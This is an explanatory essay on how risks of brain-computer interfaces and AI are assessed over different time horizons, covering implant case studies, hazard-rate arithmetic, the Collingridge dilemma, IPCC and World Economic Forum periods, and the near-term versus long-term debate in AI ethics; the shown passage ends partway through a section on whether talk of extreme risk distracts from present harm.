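# Near-term, medium-term and long-run horizons in assessing the risks of AI and neuroscience technologies

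## The technologies and the four time bands

Neurotechnology covers the devices and software that record, interpret or alter the activity of the nervous system. The software that turns brain signals into words or movements is now usually a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Public bodies, companies and ethicists assess the risks of neurotechnology and AI over very different periods. Their assessments range from products that patients already have to machines that nobody yet knows how to build. A horizon is the period, with a start and an end date, that a statement about risk covers. One way to keep horizons apart is to sort claims into four time bands: what is in use now, what research suggests for the next five years or so, what is plausible within about twenty-five years, and what is speculative.

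### One technology at four distances

Vance's *The Merge* recounts how Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a brain implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, and how he uses it to move a cursor on a screen by thinking about where it should go. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. On 28 January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

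A second implant has restored speech to a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present. He communicated at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with six or seven using his earlier methods, and kept a full-time job. The device is still a research system, connected by wires through his skin to a cart of computers, and he is the study's only participant.

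Currently, nobody sells brain implants to healthy people, and companies test them only in people ill enough to justify the risk of brain surgery. Bloomberg reported in *Musk's Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) that Neuralink hopes to put its device into a healthy person by 2030.

An implant that joins two minds is further off, and laboratory results are still far from it. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, sent only noisy yes-or-no answers between people, who were connected in groups of three without surgery. Two "senders" watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a falling block should turn. Sensors on the scalp picked up each decision, and a magnetic pulse to the back of the third person's head delivered it. A flash of light in that person's visual field meant yes, and no flash meant no. The five groups got 81 per cent of the blocks right,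 against 50 per cent for guessing, even though the experimenters' software falsified one sender's advice in ten of the sixteen trials. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect communication), the information passing from a reliable sender to the receiver measured 0.336.

The claim that "brain implants threaten the privacy of the people who have them" means something different in each of the four cases. The cursor implant outputs pointer movements and clicks. The speech implant has produced almost two million words of one man's conversation, and the researchers kept the recordings to train later software, except when he switched on a "privacy mode". For healthy users, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes the worry in *On the Horizon* (2026) that an employer could use brain data to penalise inefficient workers, or detect their emotions and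 deny them promotion. This assumes that such implants are on general sale. For joined minds, there is no device to examine. Evidence from the speech implant therefore supports the claim in only one of the four cases.

### How the devices read and alter the brain

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or words for a machine. Its capabilities depend heavily on where it records that activity. Some BCIs sit inside the skull and others on the head, a division that GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) also uses.

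Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the combined activity of very large numbers of nerve cells, blurred by the skull. It is cheap, needs no surgery and has medical uses. In April 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a wireless EEG headset that helps stroke patients regain control of an arm and hand, according to GAO's earlier overview, *Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also needs no surgery. A scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve activity with a delay of seconds. fMRI is good at showing where activity happens in the brain but poor at showing when, and the scanner fills a room.

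Some implants lie on the surface of the brain or on the membrane around it, while others have electrodes that enter the tissue and record the firing of individual cells. Choosing between them involves a tradeoff between detail and tissue damage. According to *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, surface electrodes may disturb less tissue and give steadier recordings over the years. Card and colleagues, however, credit electrodes inside the cortex with the best decoding of speech to date. Any implant carries surgical risks such as infection.

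Other devices stimulate the brain. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, for example to reduce tremor in Parkinson's disease. It is much more mature than implants that read intentions. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which Jiang and colleagues used to produce their flashes, works through a coil held against the head. A "closed-loop" device records brain activity and adjusts its stimulation in response.

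A decoder is software that infers movements, words or states from recorded brain activity. Most decoders are now AI models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A large language model is an AI model trained on text to predict what comes next. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, so its mistakes can be actions as well as sentences.

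The speech decoder of Card and colleagues works in stages. Every 20 milliseconds, the software reduces the signals from 256 electrodes to 512 measures of how often nearby cells fire and how strong the signal is. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of the 39 sounds of American English the man using it is trying to make, or whether he is silent. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence most likely to fit those sounds. When he finishes, a large language model re-ranks the candidate sentences. The system works only if he tries to speak, with or without voice. In formal tests, where he repeated sentences from a screen, it got more than 99 per cent of words right. In free conversation, he rated 53 per cent of sentences as exactly right at the first attempt, which is probably the more useful figure.

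Advances in AI can directly improve such a system. On day 600 after the surgery, the team replaced its older network with a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and kept the same electrodes. The typical wait for a finished sentence fell from 2.7 to 1.8 seconds, and the system needed little or no daily recalibration, though the team ran no formal comparison of the two decoders. On day 358, the team had already added control of the man's computer cursor, using electrodes that surgeons had placed for speech. A risk review on the day of the operation would therefore have described a device with different capabilities. GESDA's *Monitoring of brain states* also credits language models with making it possible to decode meaning without surgery, including continuous language from fMRI.

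### The four bands and the evidence each requires

In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the European Commission's independent ethics advisers call for governance "proportionate to both present capabilities and plausible future developments". Following that advice requires deciding which capabilities are present and which are plausible. To do this, we sort claims into four time bands by the kind of evidence behind them, with dates measured from December 2026.

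| Time band | Ends | Evidence a claim needs | Example among implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use now | December 2026 | People use the technology outside a research study | A paralysed patient grasps objects with a powered glove |
| Five-year band | About 2031 | Existing research results and trends point to use by then | A speech implant for use at home |
| Twenty-five-year band | About 2051 | Someone can describe the path, step by step, without being able to forecast it confidently | An implant on sale to healthy people |
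| Speculative scenario | No date | It breaks no known law of nature, but has no describable path or defensible date | An implant that merges two minds |

Arbaugh's implant does not count as "in use now", because he received it in a trial and Neuralink still had no US approval for commercial sale in September 2026, according to *中國腦機介面率先商用獲准 領先馬斯克 Neuralink* (Kang, 2026). Nor does the speech implant, despite its hours of daily use. NEO, a simpler Chinese device, does count. It has eight electrodes that rest on the membrane around the brain, and a mechanical glove that closes when the patient intends to grasp. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that China's regulator approved NEO on 13 March 2026 and that a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant on 13 July. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on the security implications of biotechnology, confirms that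 no country had approved an implantable BCI for commercial use before. Whether a technology in use works as its maker claims is a separate question that needs separate evidence.

Strong evidence for placing a technology in the five-year band includes a working result in people and progress on the remaining obstacles. Card and colleagues listed the wires through the skin as a barrier to wider use. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that the first participant in its study had spoken in real time through a fully implanted device. The announcement comes from the company and concerns one woman in an early feasibility study, so it doesn't establish when patients will be able to get such an implant, but it does make arrival by 2031 a reasonable reading of the research.

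Implants for healthy buyers belong in a later band because the remaining steps are regulatory and commercial. In the path GAO sketches, regulators and developers agree on how to assess medical implants, insurers pay for them, investment follows, costs fall, and some people without a medical need start to want one. Each step is familiar from other technologies, but none has a date. The FDA's review process is also poorly suited to enhancements because it weighs medical risks and benefits. If Neuralink implants a healthy volunteer by 2030, that event will fall within the five-year band, but a market for such implants would still belong in a later one. The bands classify claims, so a single technology can have claims in all of them.

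Joined minds fall outside any dated band. More research on brain-to-brain signalling is easy to imagine, but there is no known path from it to shared thought. *Direct Communication Between Brains* (Nam, Traylor and colleagues, 2021) found only 15 relevant publications, most of them about one-way links between two people. GESDA's *Cognitive Enhancement* discusses the related idea of fusing one brain with a computer. It explains that brains differ so much that a model would have to work neuron by neuron, which it expects to remain out of reach "for the foreseeable future". Joining two brains would involve the same difficulty for each brain.

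The boundaries are conventions, and a claim about 2032, just after the boundary at the end of 2031, may have better support than one about 2029. Official bodies have drawn the lines elsewhere. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, uses five, ten and twenty-five years, and GAO looks about ten years ahead. A single ten-year horizon would group the speech implant, which a man already uses to talk, with the consumer implant, which is still a scenario. A separate ten-year band would add less than it seems to, since claims about 2036 and 2051 both depend mainly on a described path. The bands also shift as time passes. In December 2024 GAO could still write that BCIs of the kind then in clinical trials were not on the market.

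### Four dates that are easily confused

Placing a capability in a band gives one date, the date of its arrival. An assessment of risk needs three more: when harm occurs, how long its effects last, and when action must begin. The last depends on the lead time of the safeguard, meaning the time from the decision to start until the safeguard works:

latest start = date by which the safeguard must work − lead time

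Patients can lose the use of an implant because nobody maintains it any more. Experts told GAO that some trial participants had their BCIs removed because no money or medical support was available after the trial. Suppose, with invented dates, that a speech implant reaches the US market in 2029. Neuralink expects approval for its Telepathy device by that year, according to company documents described by Quartz. A woman of forty who lost her speech to a stroke receives the implant in 2030. In 2036 the manufacturer fails, a part wears out, and she can no longer speak. If no other device fits her, the loss may last for the rest of her life, into the 2060s.

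A fund that takes over maintenance when a company closes would protect her, but it has to collect money from the first sale onwards, so it must exist by 2029. If legislation and set-up take three years, work has to start now, in 2026. The capability arrives in the five-year band, but the harm falls in the twenty-five-year band and its effects last beyond that band. An official who looked only at the date of the harm would think there were ten years left to act.

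When to act also depends on what causes the harm. Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, describe a person with ALS who communicated through an implant at home for seven years, until control became unreliable. The person's brain signals had weakened, and there was no sign of a technical fault. A maintenance fund would not have helped this patient, who needed another way to communicate before the implant became unreliable.

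## Why a statement of risk needs a date

The probability of a harmful event has no definite meaning without a period. Suppose an adviser puts the risk of a large theft of patients' recordings from speech-implant companies at 5 per cent. That is about 1 per cent a year if she means the next five years, but about 0.2 per cent a year if she means the next twenty-five. A regulator could reasonably want new security rules if the risk is at the higher rate and keep the existing ones if it is at the lower.

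### From yearly chances to totals

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it h. The chance of getting through one year without a theft is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years in a row is (1 − h)^t. The chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

chance over t years = 1 − (1 − h)^t

If the chance of a theft is 1 per cent each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of at least one theft is 4.9 per cent over five years and 22.2 per cent over twenty-five. Multiplying 1 per cent by twenty-five gives 25 per cent, which is too high because it counts a future with two thefts twice. Over a century, multiplying gives 100 per cent, but the correct figure is 63 per cent.

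The formula works only while h stays the same, and for a new technology it rarely does. Only a few trial participants have speech implants today, so there is little to steal. If companies sell them widely after 2031, more firms will hold more recordings and thieves will have more reason to attack. If the rate is, for illustration, 0.2 per cent a year for five years and 2 per cent a year for the next twenty, the chance of no theft in those 25 years is 0.998^5 × 0.98^20, or about 0.66, and the chance of at least one is about 34 per cent.

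| Assumption about the yearly rate | Chance by year 5 | Chance by year 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| 0.2% for five years, then 2% | 1.0% | 33.9% |
| 0.2% throughout (the early rate carried forward) | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1.6% throughout (the long-run total spread evenly) | 7.9% | 33.9% |

If the second row is true, an analyst who studies only the present trials correctly finds a risk of 1 per cent over five years. She carries that rate forward and reports 4.9 per cent by year twenty-five. She concludes that the risk will stay minor and that nobody needs to prepare, although the true figure is seven times as high. A colleague who studies only the long run correctly finds 34 per cent over twenty-five years, spreads it evenly and reports about 8 per cent for the first five. He calls for emergency measures against today's small trials, although the true figure for those five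 years is 1 per cent.

Five years without a theft would be only weak evidence on whether the rate of theft is constant or starts low and rises later. The chance of no theft in that time is 92 per cent if the rate is constant and 99 per cent if it rises.

Changing rates also appear in measured data. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s digest of climate physics, reports that marine heatwaves have become about twice as frequent since the 1980s. A fishery that still used the 1980s rate would underestimate the present one by about half. The summary defines extreme heat by temperatures that land areas exceeded on average once in fifty years between 1850 and 1900. Warming makes such heat more frequent, so the phrase "once in fifty years" also needs a date.

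Hazard rates suit events that either happen or don't. But some harms could build up gradually, for instance if more and more employers came to expect access to workers' neural data. A claim about such a harm needs to say how far it will have progressed by a given date, for example what share of employers will demand access by 2040.

### When work on a safeguard has to start

The subtraction used to date the maintenance fund also works for rules. Suppose a rule on consumer brain implants takes six years from first draft to entry into force, and experts expect the implants in eight years, around December 2034. Work on the rule must then start within two years, by December 2028. Officials would call the harm "medium-term", and it belongs in the twenty-five-year band, but the deadline for starting work falls well within the five-year band.

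That calculation treats the arrival date as known. Experts who expect a technology "in eight years" usually have a wide range in mind. If the implants are equally likely to arrive at any time between four and twelve years from now, and work starts in December 2028, the rule takes effect in the middle of that range, and there is an even chance that the implants arrive before it does. Starting today cuts that chance to one in four. An official who would tolerate only one chance in ten would have needed to start in the autumn of 2025.

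Greater uncertainty makes the problem worse. If the range runs from two to fourteen years, the average is still eight, but starting now leaves a one-in-three chance of being late. For anyone who wants better than even odds of being ready, uncertainty about arrival is a reason to start sooner or to find a safeguard with a shorter lead time, though people often cite it as a reason to wait. Delays in the rule matter just as much. In the original example, if the rule takes eight years instead of six, starting now gives only an even chance of being ready in time.

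A reasonable argument against starting early is that the implants may never reach the market, and early work uses money, staff and attention that present problems also need. The sensible response is to separate the stages by the resources they require. Drafting a rule and agreeing on technical standards take few resources but a long time, so they can begin early. The stages that require more resources can wait for a trigger, an observable event that officials have specified in advance.

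Writers on regulation call the gap between fast technology and slow law the "pacing problem". The 2018 Technology Liberation Front blog post *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* attributes the gap partly to users, who absorb new tools quickly and then expect better ones, and partly to governments, which have become less able to adapt. The post is opinion and offers no measurements, but if it is right, lead times estimated from older laws will be too short.

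### The Collingridge dilemma

Officials who start early may also not yet know what to guard against. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave this problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms well enough to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

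Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was plain. By then other technologies had come to depend on the car, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment, so changing the car meant changing them too.

He still thought control was possible. He advised giving up on predicting the harms and favouring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He also warned that forecasts can bring about what they predict. For example, energy planners who expect demand to grow build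 extra power stations, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows.

Some parts of a brain implant are easier to correct than others. In one speech implant, the decoder could be replaced without touching the electrodes. A software mistake is therefore fairly easy to correct, but choosing the wrong electrode may mean another operation.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, argued that following this advice still requires prediction. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have judged how much to spend on monitoring it. Keeping options open also requires prediction, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and choosing between them means predicting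 which ones people will want. Croy added that flexibility may require too great a sacrifice when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. The same could apply to someone losing their speech to ALS, who may not have time to wait for the most adjustable device.

His own solution was to treat prediction as a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could foresee its effects far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of the car. Developers who know little should pursue several designs, make sure that some are easy to correct, and narrow the choice as they learn. This seems the most useful reply for dated claims, because it replaces a choice between ignorance and hindsight with the question of how much people can know by a given year.

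Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed about forty years of experience with the dilemma and concluded that the tension between knowledge and control is real but often manageable. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with pollutants from combustion. They also did well when engineers could build in layers of protection, as in aviation, and when the danger came from research that funders could pause, as with early genetic engineering.

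Some technological risks were hard to handle because no one knew how the harm could occur until scientists discovered it, as when chemists found that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. Other hard cases were technologies whose risks depend on how people choose to use them, and loosely defined fields whose name covers many different activities. Parson put AI among the loosely defined fields, and he expected advances in both AI and neuroscience to produce more of the risks that depend on people's choices. He proposed imposing controls earlier, on weaker evidence, and designing them so that regulators can tighten or loosen them later. He acknowledged that this would shift some power from elected bodies to experts.

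By this account, the same implant can pose some problems that are easy to foresee and others that are hard. Companies have always failed and left customers without spare parts, so officials can plan now for patients who lose support for their implants. It is much harder to foresee how healthy buyers, employers and insurers would behave once implants were on general sale.

Parson was cautious about the successes he cited, noting that a few decades may be too short to judge systems that fail rarely but catastrophically. For example, an event with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year has a 95 per cent chance of not occurring in twenty-five years, even if people manage it badly.

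A technology can also change the values by which people judge it. *Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2019) examines how people gave privacy new meanings in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display. Anyone who forecasts that implants will "violate privacy" in 2051 therefore has to specify whether they are applying today's standard of privacy or a guess at the standard people will hold by then.

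Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, questioned the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. They doubted that control has to come from politicians acting on a technology from outside, since so much research now has a practical purpose from the start and assessors can debate that purpose early. They also noted that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to apply the dilemma. For NEO, the Chinese implant already on sale, it is late to change the device that the regulator approved but early to decide how a mass market should work.

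### Dated periods in climate assessment

The IPCC, which assesses climate research for governments, avoids that vagueness by tying its labels to calendar years. In its 2021 assessment, the near term is 2021–2040, the mid-term is 2041–2060 and the long term is 2081–2100. This near term would cover much of the twenty-five-year band, but readers can see the overlap from the dates.

Dates are only part of a well-formed claim. Allan and colleagues judge it "very likely" that warming will cross 2°C in 2041–2060 if greenhouse gas emissions are very high, "likely" if they are high, and "more likely than not" if they are intermediate. On the IPCC's scale, these terms mean at least 90 per cent, at least 66 per cent and more than 50 per cent. The event is also defined strictly, so a single year above 2°C does not count. Allan and colleagues give no probabilities for the emissions scenarios, so a reader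 cannot combine the three judgements into one overall chance without adding assumptions.

A claim about neurotechnology could take the same form: "If companies have sold implants to 100,000 healthy people by 2040, some employers will likely ask for the data by 2045." Critics can then dispute the condition, the event and the date separately.

The IPCC also separates the effects of a given amount of warming from the year in which it arrives. Many regional patterns at 2°C of warming are much the same regardless of the scenario or when that level is reached. Assessors of AI or implants could likewise work out what a capability would allow people to do while disagreeing about when it will arrive. The IPCC plans to give projections by both time and warming level in its next assessment, according to its *Decision 8 Working Group Outlines* (2025). Experts were reviewing the first draft of that assessment's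 physical science volume until 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026), so the 2021 periods remain the latest published.

Climate scientists can run their models over the past and compare the results with measurements. For most of the historical period, the average of the latest models stays within 0.2°C of the observed global temperature. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI or brain implants will develop. Assessors in those fields can copy climate science's reporting format, but their percentages would have much weaker support.

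### The World Economic Forum's two rankings

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, also states its time periods explicitly. Respondents rated the severity of 33 global risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, which the Forum identifies as the largest rise of any risk. Brain-computer interfaces fall under "frontier technologies", along with biotechnology, quantum computing and geoengineering, and that category ranked last over two years.

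| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 33 | 25 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and the like) | 1 | 19 |

The Forum ran the survey from 12 August to 22 September 2025 and used 1,302 responses, of which 1,105 included severity ratings. Respondents scored each risk from 1 to 7 for each period, and the Forum ranked the risks by their simple average scores. In a separate question, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came 8th, with 4 per cent of the choices, or roughly fifty people.

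AI thus ranked 8th for one year, 30th for two and 5th for ten. The one-year rank comes from a question that gave each respondent a single vote, while the two-year rank is based on an average. A small, worried minority can lift a risk into the top ten of a vote but has little effect on an average. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents saw harm from AI as fairly distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. If the second explanation is right, the low two-year rank partly reflects how the Forum defined its categories.

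These ranks cannot be converted into a hazard rate, because the two-year and ten-year scores measure severity and respondents have no separate place to record likelihood. Ranks are also relative, so a risk can climb because others fall. Geoeconomic confrontation dropped eighteen places between the two periods, which moved other risks up. AI's severity score also rose, by one of the largest amounts in the survey, so its climb is not due only to other risks falling.

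The sample is another weakness, because the World Economic Forum draws respondents from its own network rather than at random. For the *Global Risks Report 2022*, it found them in its own communities, among its advisers' professional contacts and in the Institute of Risk Management. In the latest survey, 38 per cent of respondents worked in business and 37 per cent came from Europe, while under 6 per cent came from sub-Saharan Africa. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The 2021 Global Risks Report* also suggests that people may rank risks outside their own field too low. The reviewer offers no data for this, but the worry is fair because few respondents can be expert in all 33 risks.

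Comparisons between editions need care because the risk categories and response options have changed. In 2022, the only technological risks near the top were cyber insecurity, 7th over two years, and "adverse tech advances", 8th over ten, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). AI now has its own category, so its 5th place has no exact counterpart in 2022. When asked about the current year, respondents to the 2024 edition could choose up to five risks from a list of 20, but from 2025 they had to choose one from 33, according to the World Economic Forum's *Appendix B*.

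Opinions can also change while the danger stays the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after a single event at Harvard about the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Their average estimate of the probability rose by six percentage points. None of the ten experts in the group raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The others may have learned something and reasonably changed their minds, but the danger from AI did not grow by six points during the event, so a survey shift of that size is poor evidence that a risk has changed.

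The Forum's rankings of pandemic risk followed what respondents had recently lived through, and they do not include an estimate of the chance of another pandemic in any year. *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* (GARP, 2020) reports that all five of the risks respondents considered most likely in the 2020 edition were environmental. COVID-19 spread around the world within weeks. One surprise does not discredit a ranking, since unlikely events do happen, but *World Economic Forum Pandemic Is One Risk Among Many* (Heires, 2021) reports that infectious diseases ranked first for impact in the next edition. By 2026 they had fallen to 27th in the ranking of risks over the next two years.

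## What "near-term" and "long-term" have meant in AI ethics

Writers on AI ethics use "near-term" for problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, and "long-term" for problems such as machines that escape human control. They rarely say which years either term covers. The same terms also name rival groups of researchers, so readers who see the phrase "long-term risk" may be able to infer which group the writer sides with without knowing when the risk is expected.

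### Presentists and futurists

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two factions "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI that could transform the world, such as machines far more intelligent than people. Baum traced the split to the field's early disappointments. Pioneers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to match human thinking soon. When that did not happen, most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and some avoided more ambitious work for fear of losing respectability. The success of deep learning and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) revived the older ambition, and presentists pushed back. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that "hand-wringing"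 over an existential threat was a distraction from the discrimination that algorithms were already causing.

Baum found two motives among futurists. Some want to build general intelligence because they see it as the field's grandest scientific goal. Others argue on ethical grounds that if every life counts equally, and far more people may live in the future than now, then anything that could end or redirect civilisation outweighs most present problems. Presentists prefer problems they can observe and systems they can test. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum found it ironic that the belief that all lives count equally leads some people to fight racial bias in criminal sentencing and others to set that bias aside because its effects may not last.

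He proposed a different dividing line between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could work together on professional norms, on technical research that makes any AI safer, and on policy. He advised them to lead with near-term problems because researchers and officials already care about those, and he expected their concern to persist as AI advanced. This political strategy depends on norms lasting for decades, and his evidence that they would is a comparison with norms against slavery, racism and sexism.

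Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the two sets of concerns are connected and that it is a mistake to separate them. Policies, research directions and collaborations set up for today's problems could strongly affect how later ones turn out. People who work on today's problems can also learn from the forecasting and contingency planning of those who work on long-term ones. For instance, a law on biased hiring software might give a regulator staff and powers that it could later use to oversee much more capable systems.

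Researchers in the two groups still collaborate mostly within their own group. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each paper as "safety" (control of advanced systems and extreme risk), "ethics" (present harms such as bias) or a mixture. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one group.

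The division may be less sharp than that figure suggests, since 51 per cent of those authors used keywords from both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the groups, and concluded that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the group labels at random, so most of that dependence comes from the structure of the network rather than from the division.

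### Four dimensions behind two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined what "near-term" and "long-term" refer to and found that even a single author can define the two terms by different criteria. For example, a 2017 guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI.

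Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, all of them matters of degree. "Capabilities" is about whether research addresses current AI systems or much more advanced ones. "Impacts" is about whether it addresses immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future. "Certainty" runs from issues that people understand fairly well to speculative ones. "Extremity" is about whether research considers effects of every size or gives priority to very large ones. They treat the first two dimensions as different meanings of "near" and "long", and the other two mainly as reasons why people choose one kind of work over another.

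The table sorts three issues along all four dimensions. The first two are based on examples in this literature.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racially biased software advises judges on sentences | Current | Longer prison terms now; lost earnings and broken families for decades | Good evidence of bias, much less on its lasting effect on inequality | Severe for a defendant; large for society if many courts use it |
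| Apps that collect personal data change what people expect to keep private | Current | Gradual, over decades | Collection is easy to document, changing expectations are not | Small for each person, but across whole populations |
| An AI that can do every office job goes on sale | Much more advanced | Layoffs within months of its release | Low, since it depends on price, law and employers | Very large |

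Under the usual two labels, the first two issues would be near-term and the third long-term. Yet the first two could still affect people in 2050, and the third could put people out of work almost as soon as the product appears. Even an AI that nobody has built can affect people today, because companies racing to build it use money and electricity whether or not they succeed.

The third row also shows a weakness in the scheme. Prunkl and Whittlestone measure impacts from the present, so if the office AI arrives in 2045, the layoffs count as distant even though they immediately follow its release. Their "impacts" dimension combines when harm occurs with how long it lasts. The scheme also needs to specify how many years count as "lasting", since a philosopher concerned with the next million years could accept everything in the first row and still consider the harm brief.

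Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the two labels had led researchers to neglect issues that combine near-term and long-term concerns, especially the lasting effects of current systems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how current systems could change the chance of human extinction from other causes.

The labels also hide what people disagree about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI within 25 years, and concluded that it was no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was over whether work on the problem today is important and likely to help. People also disagree about how fast AI will progress and whether they owe more to those alive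 now and to the worst off. Evidence about AI could change someone's mind about the speed of progress, but it would not settle the moral question.

### Baum's medium-term hypothesis

Even if presentists and futurists disagree about the near and long term, they might agree about the period in between. Baum (2020) hypothesizes in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* that there is an intermediate period in which AI and its accompanying social issues matter from both perspectives. The alternative is a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and too unimportant to interest futurists.

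Baum listed six ways to define the periods: by date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact or urgency. He defined near-term and long-term AI by different criteria. Near-term AI already exists, or developers are building it along a clear path that needs no major breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is everything between the two.

These definitions do not depend on calendar dates. The US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. If the Air Force installed targeting software from 2020 in the bomber and never replaced it, Baum would still call that software near-term AI in 2055. Human-level AI would count as long-term even if it arrived within a few years.

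The hypothesis can hold in two ways. Medium-term technology might resemble today's and also shape human-level AI, or the social issues might persist. Autonomous weapons are an example of the second. Presentists worry about whether such weapons can tell soldiers from civilians, and futurists worry that competition over them could contribute to a race towards more powerful AI. Both depend on continuity. Baum wrote that presentists would be unlikely to take an interest if human-level AI were 500 years away.

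His evidence was mixed. It was strongest for institutions, because they last. For example, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War. He found it unclear whether AI developers could cooperate when each gains by cutting corners. For companies, he thought much would depend on whether research towards human-level AI makes money along the way, since profit would give them a reason to resist regulation. He thought armed forces were likely to stay involved in AI, but could not say how important they would be in developing its most advanced forms.

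Baum's main claim was that the stated values of presentists and futurists should lead them to common ground. He did not test this by asking any of them, though he acknowledged that what matters in practice is whether they would actually find it. His sketches of each group's interest rising or falling over time are illustrations without data, and he left questions about the future technology itself to computer scientists.

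The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* makes a similar case and recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, where current research gives some guidance and harmful practices may not yet have taken hold. That window would cross the boundary between the five-year and twenty-five-year bands. It is meant to address the Collingridge dilemma, but the essay gives no past case in which looking that far ahead worked.

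### Does talk of extreme risk distract from present harm?

Crawford's 2016 complaint grew into a much larger dispute after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The critics' strongest argument concerns institutions, which have limited money, staff and time. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously, but they object to a way of reasoning under which present harms can never take priority.

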